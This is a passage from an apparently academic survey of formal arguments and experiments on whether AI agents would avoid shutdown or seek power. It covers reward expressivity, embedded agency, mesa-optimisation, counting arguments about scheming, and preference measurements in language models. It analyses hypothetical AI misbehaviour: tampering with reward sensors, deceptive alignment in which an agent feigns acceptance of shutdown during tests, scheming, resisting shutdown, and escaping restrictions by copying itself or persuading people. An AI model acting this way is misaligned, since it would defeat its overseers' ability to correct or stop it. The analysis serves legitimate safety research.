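A count of reward functions covers only the goals that a reward function can express. Many researchers assume the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for rewards that depend only on the current step and not on the agent's history. In their setup, a designer can define a learning agent's task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. For each kind of definition, they proved that some tasks have no suitable reward function of this kind.

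One example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward function makes the four policies that follow this rule better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. A robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it either rings a bell or stays silent. Its owner wants it to ring in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Each room contributes its own reward to the total, so the values of the four policies must satisfy

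$$V(\text{ring, silent}) + V(\text{silent, ring}) = V(\text{ring, ring}) + V(\text{silent, silent}),$$

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies tie for best, the two unacceptable ones must tie with them. Abel and colleagues' own version has the same structure, with an agent that must take each of two actions in exactly one state.

Some of their counterexamples are less interesting. In one that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, a difference few designers would care about. But Abel and colleagues found failures even when they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies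 became more varied. The paper also proves that Alice may be able to express a task with a reward function in each of several environments but not with one reward function for all of them. It does give an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

Alice can often solve the problem by adding information to the state. If the grid robot's state includes its last move, she can reward it for repeating that move. But the number of states grows quickly. Recording the last ten moves, each in one of four directions, multiplies it by more than a million. Adding history also affects the theorems about shutdown. If the state records the agent's whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so shutdown becomes an endless sequence of new states and the agent can never stay in one.

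She could also use more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always characterise a set of policies that don't randomise. For the bell robot, one signal could count the rooms where it rings and another the rooms where it stays silent. The owner would then accept any policy that scores at least 1 on both.

*Three Dogmas* connects these limits to the axioms of expected utility. It reports a result by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can capture a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about timing. Completeness is one of the four, so a reward function can't represent the preferences of someone who finds a walk on the beach and a good breakfast incomparable. Any count of reward functions therefore leaves out the agents with preferential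 gaps that Thornley describes, which might have no reason to avoid shutdown.

Other results don't depend on this kind of reward. Marklund and colleagues' model assigns rewards to whole sequences of events, so it can express the grid robot's task if the agent's observations record its moves. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to their bound on the information in a safe objective, though the bound still depends on their other conditions.

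### An agent inside its world

Real AI systems run on hardware that other things in the world can damage, copy or switch off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), crediting Orseau and Ring, calls the usual separation of agent and environment a "Cartesian dualist perspective" because it resembles Descartes's separation of mind and body. An agent modelled as separate from its environment has no body to protect, so the modeller has to add its death explicitly, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares did.

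*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world. One obstacle is working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. An MDP specifies what would follow from each action, including actions the agent will never take. But an embedded agent's decision process is part of the environment, so it's less clear what to hold fixed when the agent considers another action. For instance, if the same program runs on two machines, it makes little sense for one copy to imagine changing its decision while the other copy's stays the same.

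Another obstacle is that the agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it can't include every detail. A warehouse robot's memory is part of the warehouse, so a complete map would have to contain a complete copy of itself. The agent must also reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other. Everitt and colleagues' chess program does a little of this when it considers rewriting its utility function, but it can't alter any other part of itself.

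The problem affects even AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent that considers every environment in a very broad class, roughly those that a computer could simulate, and acts optimally given its beliefs about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI falls outside this class. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the first can't include the true environment among its hypotheses, so proofs that assume it does no longer apply.

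It isn't obvious whether embedding makes AI systems more or less dangerous. An embedded agent has hardware to defend and more ways around its restrictions. But it has to work with a simplified model of the world and may misunderstand its own parts, so it can't follow the optimal plans in the theorems. Demski and Garrabrant's informal survey describes what the existing proofs leave out, but it doesn't offer a replacement model, so it doesn't establish what a better proof would conclude.

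### When the agent can reach its reward signal

In an MDP, reward is a number that the modeller attaches to a state. In a real system, it is a signal that travels through a physical channel, and the agent may be able to interfere with that channel. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. They argue that the agent can never separate the signal from what the signal is about. If people send a high reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

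Consider a cleaning robot with a sensor that sends a 1 when the floor is clean. All its experience fits two hypotheses about its goal: that the floor should be clean, and that the sensor should send a 1. If the robot tapes over the sensor so that it always sends a 1, the signal isn't evidence against the second hypothesis, because under that hypothesis a 1 is success.

Some invented numbers show how sure the robot has to be before it interferes. Suppose ordinary cleaning is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis. The robot could also spend a little of its time fixing the sensor at 1 and clean for the rest. That is worth 1 if the signal is what matters and 0.85 if the floor is. With probability $q$ on the signal, interfering is better when

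$$q + 0.85(1-q) > 0.9,$$

which means when $q$ is above 1/3. If interfering meant giving up cleaning altogether, and a dirty floor were worth 0, $q$ would have to be above 0.9. A robot that thinks its goal is probably the clean floor may therefore still interfere, as long as doing so is cheap.

The robot in the off-switch game also learns about its goal from people, but unlike Cohen and colleagues' agent, it gives no weight to the possibility that the human's decision is itself the valuable thing. The reassuring result therefore requires designers to build in an assumption about what the human's decision is evidence of, because the robot can't learn this from the signal alone.

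Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about each:

- **Myopia**, where the agent considers only the near future.
- **Imitation learning**, where it copies people instead of pursuing reward.
- **Quantilization**, where it picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one.
- **Risk aversion**, where it avoids plans that might turn out very badly.
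- **Inverse reinforcement learning**, where it infers a goal from people's behaviour.

In a popular article for The Decoder, they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This claim is much stronger than the claim that an agent may tamper with its reward. It also requires that the agent can overpower the people who guard the reward signal and that, once in control, it keeps benefiting from using more resources to protect the signal. The second requirement resembles Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument about cheap lunches, and it fails if a small, secure computer is good enough for the agent.

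A modeller can represent tampering in an MDP by adding states for the sensor's condition, such as "taped over". But she has to think of each method of tampering in advance, and the most worrying methods are the ones she overlooks.

### Power in decision trees

Tarsney uses decision trees instead of MDPs. The agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome, and only that outcome has utility. At any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow gives it a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney treats a position as more powerful when it offers the agent a larger set of these lotteries.

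Tarsney then considers a random agent, an expected-utility maximiser whose goals nobody knows. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions and practically never makes the agent indifferent to everything. When the agent is indifferent between two options, it picks one at random. Tarsney defines four ways one option can give more power than another, and asks whether a random agent would choose the one that gives more.

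| The more powerful option's lotteries include | A random agent chooses the more powerful option |
|---|---|
| All of the other option's lotteries, and more | More often than not, but not always |
| All of the other option's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | More often than not, but not always |

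A relabelled copy is what remains the same when outcomes trade places, as when shutdown and A trade places in the lobby.

Adding a fourth exit that leads from the room to shutdown illustrates the first row. Since only final outcomes count, the agent now loses nothing by going through the door. It prefers the door in the 3 cases out of 4 in which A, B or C is best. When shutdown is best, it is indifferent and goes through the door half the time, so overall it chooses the door with probability 7/8.

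The second row describes something like money or computing power that makes the agent better at achieving any goal. Any random agent would accept at least a small risk to get it. If the agent values the stronger position at 0.9, the weaker one at 0.7 and failure at 0, it will accept up to about a 22% risk of failure.

Tarsney uses an example to show why the result in the third row is so weak. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. But both shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra option is useful only to agents that would have gone down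 anyway.

These definitions also cover several of Omohundro's drives. After shutdown, an agent has one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. Tarsney suggests that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as shutdown does. He admits that this is a slight idealisation, but it may be a large one, because people are likely to treat a machine that has refused to shut down differently from one that is off, even if it then does nothing. Free information also never reduces power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

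Tarsney's trees have no summed rewards and no single shutdown state, but the Dreamland objection still partly applies to them. If Dreamland has ten possible outcomes and the room behind the door has three, Dreamland's lotteries include a relabelled copy of the room's, so the third definition ranks Dreamland higher. The first definition doesn't rank the two, since neither set of lotteries includes the other. The objection doesn't apply to the results that avoid relabelling, but those results cover fewer choices.

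### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they often can't be compared using Tarsney's definitions. He proves that any definition that fixes this must use information about the agent's goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two kinds of power. With four outcomes, the agent can remove any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. Or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

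| Agent | Removing the worst outcome | Boosting the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither description identifies which outcome is the exception, so both treat the four outcomes alike. Someone who knows only that no outcome is special therefore can't predict the agent's choice. Turner and colleagues' formula gives every state a number for its power, but only after the modeller has chosen a distribution of rewards, and that distribution supplies the missing information about goals.

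*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. It includes every possible lottery, so the agent can avoid its worst outcome and guarantee its best. No expected-utility maximiser could prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. An agent may still decline to seek it if its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up a lot. Tarsney adds that if future AI systems operate in a world of many competing powers, like the present one, opportunities to gain such power may be rare and his results may predict little.

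His theorems also don't show that one agent's power reduces another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. That is likely between people and a misaligned system, but it is a further assumption.

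### What an informative model would need

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need in order to test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on the claim itself. They compare the task to checking an argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this, however accurate it is in other ways. They go through the argument for extinction in the same manner and work out what a model must contain to represent each step:

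- **Human concepts are not basic parts of the model.** A model in which the agent's two actions are "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying what people want.
- **The agent can change or dismantle almost anything.** Many virtual environments fail because most of their objects are inert.
- **Some outcomes represent human extinction.**
- **The agent has some way around its restrictions.** It might act through others, copy itself, attack restrictions that exist inside its world or do something its designer didn't foresee.
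- **The modeller tried to describe reality reasonably accurately.** Chess is a good model of the game people play but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.

They illustrate the fourth condition with a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade somebody outside to carry out its plans, upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or discover an unknown way to manipulate people. An ordinary MDP would represent the circle by leaving out the action of crossing it, so the robot would stay inside forever.

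The earlier toy models each meet some of these conditions. The Bit Universe lets the agent burn any bit, but it doesn't represent the people in region $h$, so the reader has to imagine them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model starts with a list of everything the human values, so it fails the first condition. Turner and colleagues' MDPs need not contain any people.

Kovarik and colleagues add a different kind of condition: an outstanding team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple MDPs and some forms of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't. A model that fails only this condition can still be useful for experiments, but nobody can prove theorems about what its best strategies do.

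They worry that each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to solve. Experiments might not help either, since they could require building the kind of system whose danger is in question. The risk of extinction could then be real and still be "invisible to current scientific methods". They present this as a possibility, without proving it. Their conditions also come from one argument, although they expect similar conditions to apply to other arguments.

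One suggestion is to divide the question into parts simple enough to study separately, which is roughly what the toy models already do. This works if the parts don't interfere with each other, but some do. The off-switch game assumes that the robot can't tamper with the human's decision, while Cohen and colleagues study an agent that may want to tamper with whatever people use to tell it their wishes. Someone who wants to know whether a capable robot would leave its switch alone needs a model that includes both the switch and the possibility of tampering, because the two papers' results can't simply be added together.

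## Goals as separate, interchangeable parts

Every count of goals so far has varied only the goal and kept the rest of the agent and its world the same. All 24 arrangements of rewards in the lobby belong to an agent with the same map, patience and skill at working out where each action leads. Whether such a count is informative about a trained system depends on how closely the system's goal is tied to its other parts.

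### Storing, swapping and counting

Modellers assume that an agent's goal is stored separately from its abilities, so they can replace the goal without changing anything else. The possible goals then form a collection, and modellers can count them or draw one at random.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) sets out the standard way to store a goal. The agent has a world-model, which describes what it would observe in each state and how its actions change the state, and a separate utility function that scores whole courses of events. A drone that delivers a pizza and a drone that delivers a bomb can share a world-model and differ only in their utility functions. An agent with a harmless goal can still be dangerous if its world-model is wrong, because a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address will set the pizza down in traffic.

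Separating an agent's goal from its world-model on paper does not guarantee that anyone can find the two parts in the agent. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal. Suppose the lobby's door leads only to B, and the agent gets 0 if the exit fails. An agent that values B at 0.9 and gives the exit a 70% chance of working expects 0.63 from the door. An agent that values B at 0.7 and gives the exit a 90% chance also expects 0.63, so the two agents make the same choice whatever shutdown is worth.

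An observer who already knows the goal can learn more. In one of Levine's examples, a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works, and the observer varies the probability of that condition until an optimal agent switches treatments. The observer can infer what the agent believes about the treatments' effects from the switching point, but only because the observer knows the agent wants to cure the patient.

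The usual support for treating goals as interchangeable is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, roughly that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that somebody could change a particular system's goal and leave its abilities intact. If a programmer reverses the scores in a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions, the program will look just as far ahead for ways to lose. But a player who has only memorised a good reply to every common position has no scores to reverse, and the replies she knows are all ways to win.

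Counting goals also requires a view about how likely each one is. Tarsney treats all outcomes alike because his random agent represents an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. That is a reasonable starting point for a prediction, but training may make some goals far more likely than others, whether or not the observer knows it.

### Objectives inside a learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, applied this picture to machine learning. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well on the developer's objective. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimiser too, with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its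 objective a *mesa-objective*. Hubinger and colleagues expect training on varied tasks to favour mesa-optimisers, since one general search procedure can take less space than storing a separate answer for every situation.

All three steps are present here. The definition requires a stored objective. Combining the same search with a different objective would produce an equally capable system with a different aim. Many objectives would lead to the same behaviour in training, so there are many possible objectives to count.

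Many more goals fit a system's behavior in training if the system understands that it is being trained. If developers retrain any agent that refuses shutdown during tests, an agent that wants A accepts shutdown in the tests so that nobody changes its goal, then pursues A once the tests are over. Agents that want B or C do the same. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Passing the tests is then no evidence against any of these goals, and Grace (2022) writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the real utility function "could be just about anything".

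One case in the paper fits the assumption less well. A mesa-optimiser may build a model of what its developers want and pursue whatever that model describes. Its goal then depends on its knowledge, so learning more about the developers' wishes changes what it aims for, and anyone correcting a mistake in the goal would also have to correct a belief.

### Clean and messy goals

Whether trained systems contain anything like a stored objective is an open question. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. A *clean* system has something like a general engine for achieving goals, pointed at a particular goal. In a *messy* system, the goals and abilities are tangled together in a patchwork of habits, rules of thumb and drives, as they mostly are in people.

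Grace describes an extreme case, a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without representing a tidy house. To make it mess up the house instead, a programmer would have to rewrite the reflexes one by one, whereas a robot that plans with a map and a score would need only one change to the score. The reflex robot also wouldn't look for a new route if somebody blocked the hallway. A modeller could still count the possible sets of reflexes, but most sets would make the robot walk into walls, so the result wouldn't be a count of goals.

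Real systems probably lie between the two robots. Grace calls every real goal-directed thing, including people, a "pseudo-agent", because no physical system maximises utility exactly. She also doubts that the market will push systems all the way to being maximisers. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, customers have a reason to buy something less single-minded. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

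Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. These models absorb human values from the same text as their knowledge, and the values help them pick out what is relevant. An intelligence without values would face the *frame problem*: an open world has far too many possible consequences to check, so it needs some way to ignore nearly all of them.

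This is a good objection to the idea that an intellect could be finished first and given its goal at the end, but it is less convincing against the idea that one goal could be swapped for another. Heylighen also holds that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts. A model that drafts a contract for one user and attacks the same contract for another is using the same abilities for opposed goals. The text it learned from describes what both swindlers and honest people find relevant.

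Messiness doesn't make a system safe, either. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can apply to a messy system if training it on different rewards would redirect it. But the swap of goals then happens during training, where a new reward may also change the system's abilities.

### One agent and its rearranged values

Thorstad objects to the last step, which moves from many possible goals to a likely one. He imagines an agent who values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make her avoid shutdown, but she acts on the values she has. Facts about rearranged values are therefore *motivationally inert*, meaning that we can infer little about her behaviour from them unless she could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

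He compares this to a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. The man values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, yet it isn't mere luck that he has the values he has. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values, so three quarters of them favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

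In the lobby, equal weights gave a 75% chance that the agent avoids shutdown. Suppose instead that training makes "shutdown is best" 20 times as likely as each of "A is best", "B is best" and "C is best". The chance of avoidance is then 3 in 23, or about 13%. The effect of adding more exits depends on what the weights apply to.

| How likely each ending is to be best | 3 exits | 99 exits |
|---|---|---|
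| All endings equally likely | 75% | 99% |
| Shutdown 20 times as likely as each exit | 13% | 83% |
| Shutdown favoured 20 to 3 over all exits together | 13% | 13% |

Thorstad's comparison supports the bottom row, which would be right if the agent learned something general in training, such as accepting shutdown when asked. The middle row would be right if every ending were a separate chance for the agent to learn a value that is too high. A developer who knows only that training favours shutdown can't tell which row applies.

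She also can't be sure that the weights apply outside training. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns states the agent has never seen, where its record doesn't determine the rewards. If there is a 90% chance that the lesson about shutdown carries over to the new situation, and equal weights apply otherwise, the agent avoids shutdown about 19% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it does so 44% of the time. The agent could behave identically in training in both cases.

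Tarsney's version of the argument needs the count only as evidence of a default tendency, not as a prediction. He adds the premise that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they deploy a new agent, that training has removed this tendency. He is unsure whether that premise is true. On this reading, 75% is the starting estimate and 13% is the estimate after accounting for training, and the dispute is about how much a developer knows when adjusting from one to the other.

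Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But a clean agent could reach that conclusion without acting on it, because moral knowledge would go into its world-model and could leave its stored goal unchanged. In a messy agent, by contrast, learning that something is cruel might well change how much the agent wants to do it. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the counting than against the assumption that goals are separate from knowledge, which makes the counting possible.

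Grace gives another reason to doubt that rearrangements resemble training errors. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. If a system learns values as well as generators learn faces, its errors should be small shifts. Suppose an agent is trained to value shutdown at 0.9 and the other endings at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each value it learns is off by up to 0.1. It still values shutdown at 0.8 or more and everything else at 0.7 or less, so it never avoids shutdown. A rearrangement that swaps the 0.9 and the 0.2 changes each by 0.7, which is a much larger error. Grace makes an exception for deceptive systems, whose real goals could be far from the target. Errors can also be large where training never distinguished two goals, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

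### Gallow's random desires

It is unclear how much would follow even if the goals were a random draw. Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent named Sia has desires and that, without careful planning, those desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He acknowledges that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it, but sets the point aside.

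He gives every possible world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. Before anyone knows her desires, the expected number is the same for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and knowing one world's number doesn't help predict another's. For some results, he also assumes that the numbers all come from the same bell curve. He then asks what Sia will choose if she maximises expected utility.

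In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. If she can shut down or stay on and has nothing to decide afterwards, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more than two options, or later decisions to make, random desires make some choices more likely than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

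Sia somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, while two others each lead to one of two further worlds with equal probability. If her desires are drawn at random from a bell curve, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging the values of two worlds pulls an uncertain act's value towards the middle, so that act is less often the best of the three (and less often the worst).

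Sia also favours acts that leave her more choices later, such as going through the lobby's door. If chance picked the exit instead of her, the door would be best only half the time.

Finally, she tends to keep her desires. In Gallow's example, she will receive *a* or *b*. If she changes her desires, her later self will take *a*. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she now prefers. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing the one world where she changes them with the better of the two where she keeps them. If the values she assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

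None of this amounts to a general bias towards survival or power. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, Sia is more likely to choose it if her desires are random. With at most two rounds, five possible endings and desires drawn from a bell curve, she pulls the trigger in the first round about 64% of the time. She is as likely to value a world in which she dies above average as below it, so survival has no special status.

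The claim that an agent would seek power has a similar problem. Improving its own mind may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. Removing humans might also leave it with fewer decisions to make. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, but Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about desires that are supposed to be unknown. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even with no limits on what agents can want, the convergence argument needs an account of what it is for an act to "promote" a goal.

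Tarsney does find a sense in which random agents seek power. He and Gallow disagree largely because they let agents care about different things. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about which act she took to reach them. Gallow thinks this is more realistic, since an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources.

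For example, an agent might be able to set the probability of outcome A anywhere between 40% and 60%, with B as the only alternative. A free upgrade would widen that range to between 10% and 90%.

| What the agent values | Chance that it takes the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Only whether it gets A or B | 100% |
| A and B, plus a liking or dislike of upgrading that is typically a tenth as strong | 93% |
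| Unrelated values for A and B with and without the upgrade | 62% |

The values are independent draws from bell curves centred on zero. The top row is Tarsney's and the bottom row is Gallow's. Developers who reward finished tasks probably produce agents nearer the top. Gallow's results show that not knowing an agent's desires isn't enough reason to predict that it will seek power. They are weaker evidence about agents whose training has made them care mainly about results.

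### Belrose and Pope on counting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the most direct attack on this way of reasoning. It mainly disputes an argument, discussed by Carlsmith, for expecting *scheming*, where a system behaves well in training to gain power later. The argument is that only a few goals would make a system sincerely do what its developers reward, while a great many would give it a reason to pretend. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems that understand their situation and are trained by ordinary methods.

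Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 1,000 new pictures in $2^{1000}$ ways. All of them are compatible with a perfect record in training, but only one is entirely correct. Judging by the count alone, we would expect the network to do no better than chance, yet networks usually do well on new pictures. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possibilities gives no information about which one training will select, and they reject the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when we know no reason to favour any of them.

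They also argue against *goal realism*, their name for the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that causes its behaviour. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals only summarises many smaller patterns of behaviour. If goal reductionism is right, a system has no separate part that training could fill with a random goal. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

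Hubinger answered that the parallel counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training selects settings of a network's parameters, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Suppose a tiny network has 100 bits of parameters. A general rule for recognising cats fixes 20 of them, which leaves $2^{80}$ settings that implement it. Memorising the training pictures fixes 60, which leaves $2^{40}$. The general rule has about a trillion times as many settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise.

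Counting settings doesn't automatically favour scheming. If 1,000 different goals would each lead a system to scheme, scheming gains an advantage of about 10 bits. That advantage disappears if the machinery for reasoning about training and hiding the goal takes more than 10 bits beyond what an honest system needs. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network, and an honest system may need much of the same machinery to do its work.

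Carlsmith's report had already used what he calls a *hazy* version of the argument instead of a strict count. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to be a schemer and still do well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we know something about how training selects. In the overfitting example, people do know something about this, because they have watched networks generalise for years, so the example doesn't refute the hazy version. But the hazy version doesn't give a number, and "substantial" could mean 25% or much less.

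The evidence from overfitting is also narrower than Belrose and Pope need. New pictures of cats resemble the training pictures, whereas the argument about scheming concerns a system that notices a difference between training and use. CoinRun is closer to that case, and its agent would have missed the coin whether it had a stored goal or only a habit of running right. Goal reductionism therefore doesn't rule out bad behaviour in new situations, but it makes one kind less likely, in which a system works out that it should protect a particular goal and plans how to get around its developers.

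## Measurements of language models against the assumptions

Belrose, Pope and Carlsmith disagree partly about what trained systems are like, and experiments can settle some of that disagreement. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models for properties of the idealised agent, including consistent preferences, steady pursuit of one goal and a tendency to avoid shutdown. They mostly infer these properties from a model's choices, its mistakes or the quality of its work.

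### Fitting a utility function to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

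To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The prediction for a pair of outcomes depends on

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the two bell curves and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. The predicted probability of choosing the first outcome is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the property right has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time.

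To test the fit, the researchers used these numbers to predict choices they had left out of it. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles like the one in the pizza example were also rarer in larger models, and the largest produced them in fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. A model that flipped a coin for every choice would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles.

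Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The outcomes compared were proposed policies and numbers of lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery was to the expected utility of the outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election result.

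These results fit the idealised agent well, but they leave the completeness axiom largely untested. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing confidence in the answers as a sign of completeness, but a person forced to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might also answer confidently. An experimenter could test for gaps by adding a small bonus to one option, as Thornley does with the egg.

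### Answers that change with the question

Some of a model's apparent indifference may come from the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome 50% of the time when the question is asked in both orders, and so does a model that is indifferent between them. Averaging over the two orders removes this bias from the ranking but doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

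*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews studies in which models' judgments changed with the order of the options, the wording or the way the researchers asked. In one, language models that compared answers in pairs produced cycles, so the final ranking depended on which answer served as the baseline. The paper itself proposes that a single model's repeated choices may combine several different orderings, as the votes of the company board did.

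A stricter test changes an outcome in a way that should matter. If a model prefers a cleaner river to a new park, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the same park. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders" from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, each with seven versions of one outcome, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

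| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model works through the question before it answers. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small ones more consistent.

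The percentages make the models look worse than they are, because a single drop anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If drops at different steps were independent, a score of 74.3% would mean that about 95% of the steps kept the right order, and 25.3% would mean that about 80% did. The measure can also overstate performance. A model that always answers "A" passes, because its score is 50% at every step and never falls. Ajayi and colleagues also use other measures of the trend. One language model wrote the ladders and another checked their order, so some failures may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as an improvement.

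A utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices even if the model reverses itself on closely related questions. The disagreement about size is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from very weak to very strong, whereas Ajayi and colleagues' figures come from three versions of one recent model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and also found that preferences became stronger and more coherent with capability. Coherence may improve a lot between weak and competent models and then depend more on training than on size, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

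### Preferences that do not motivate

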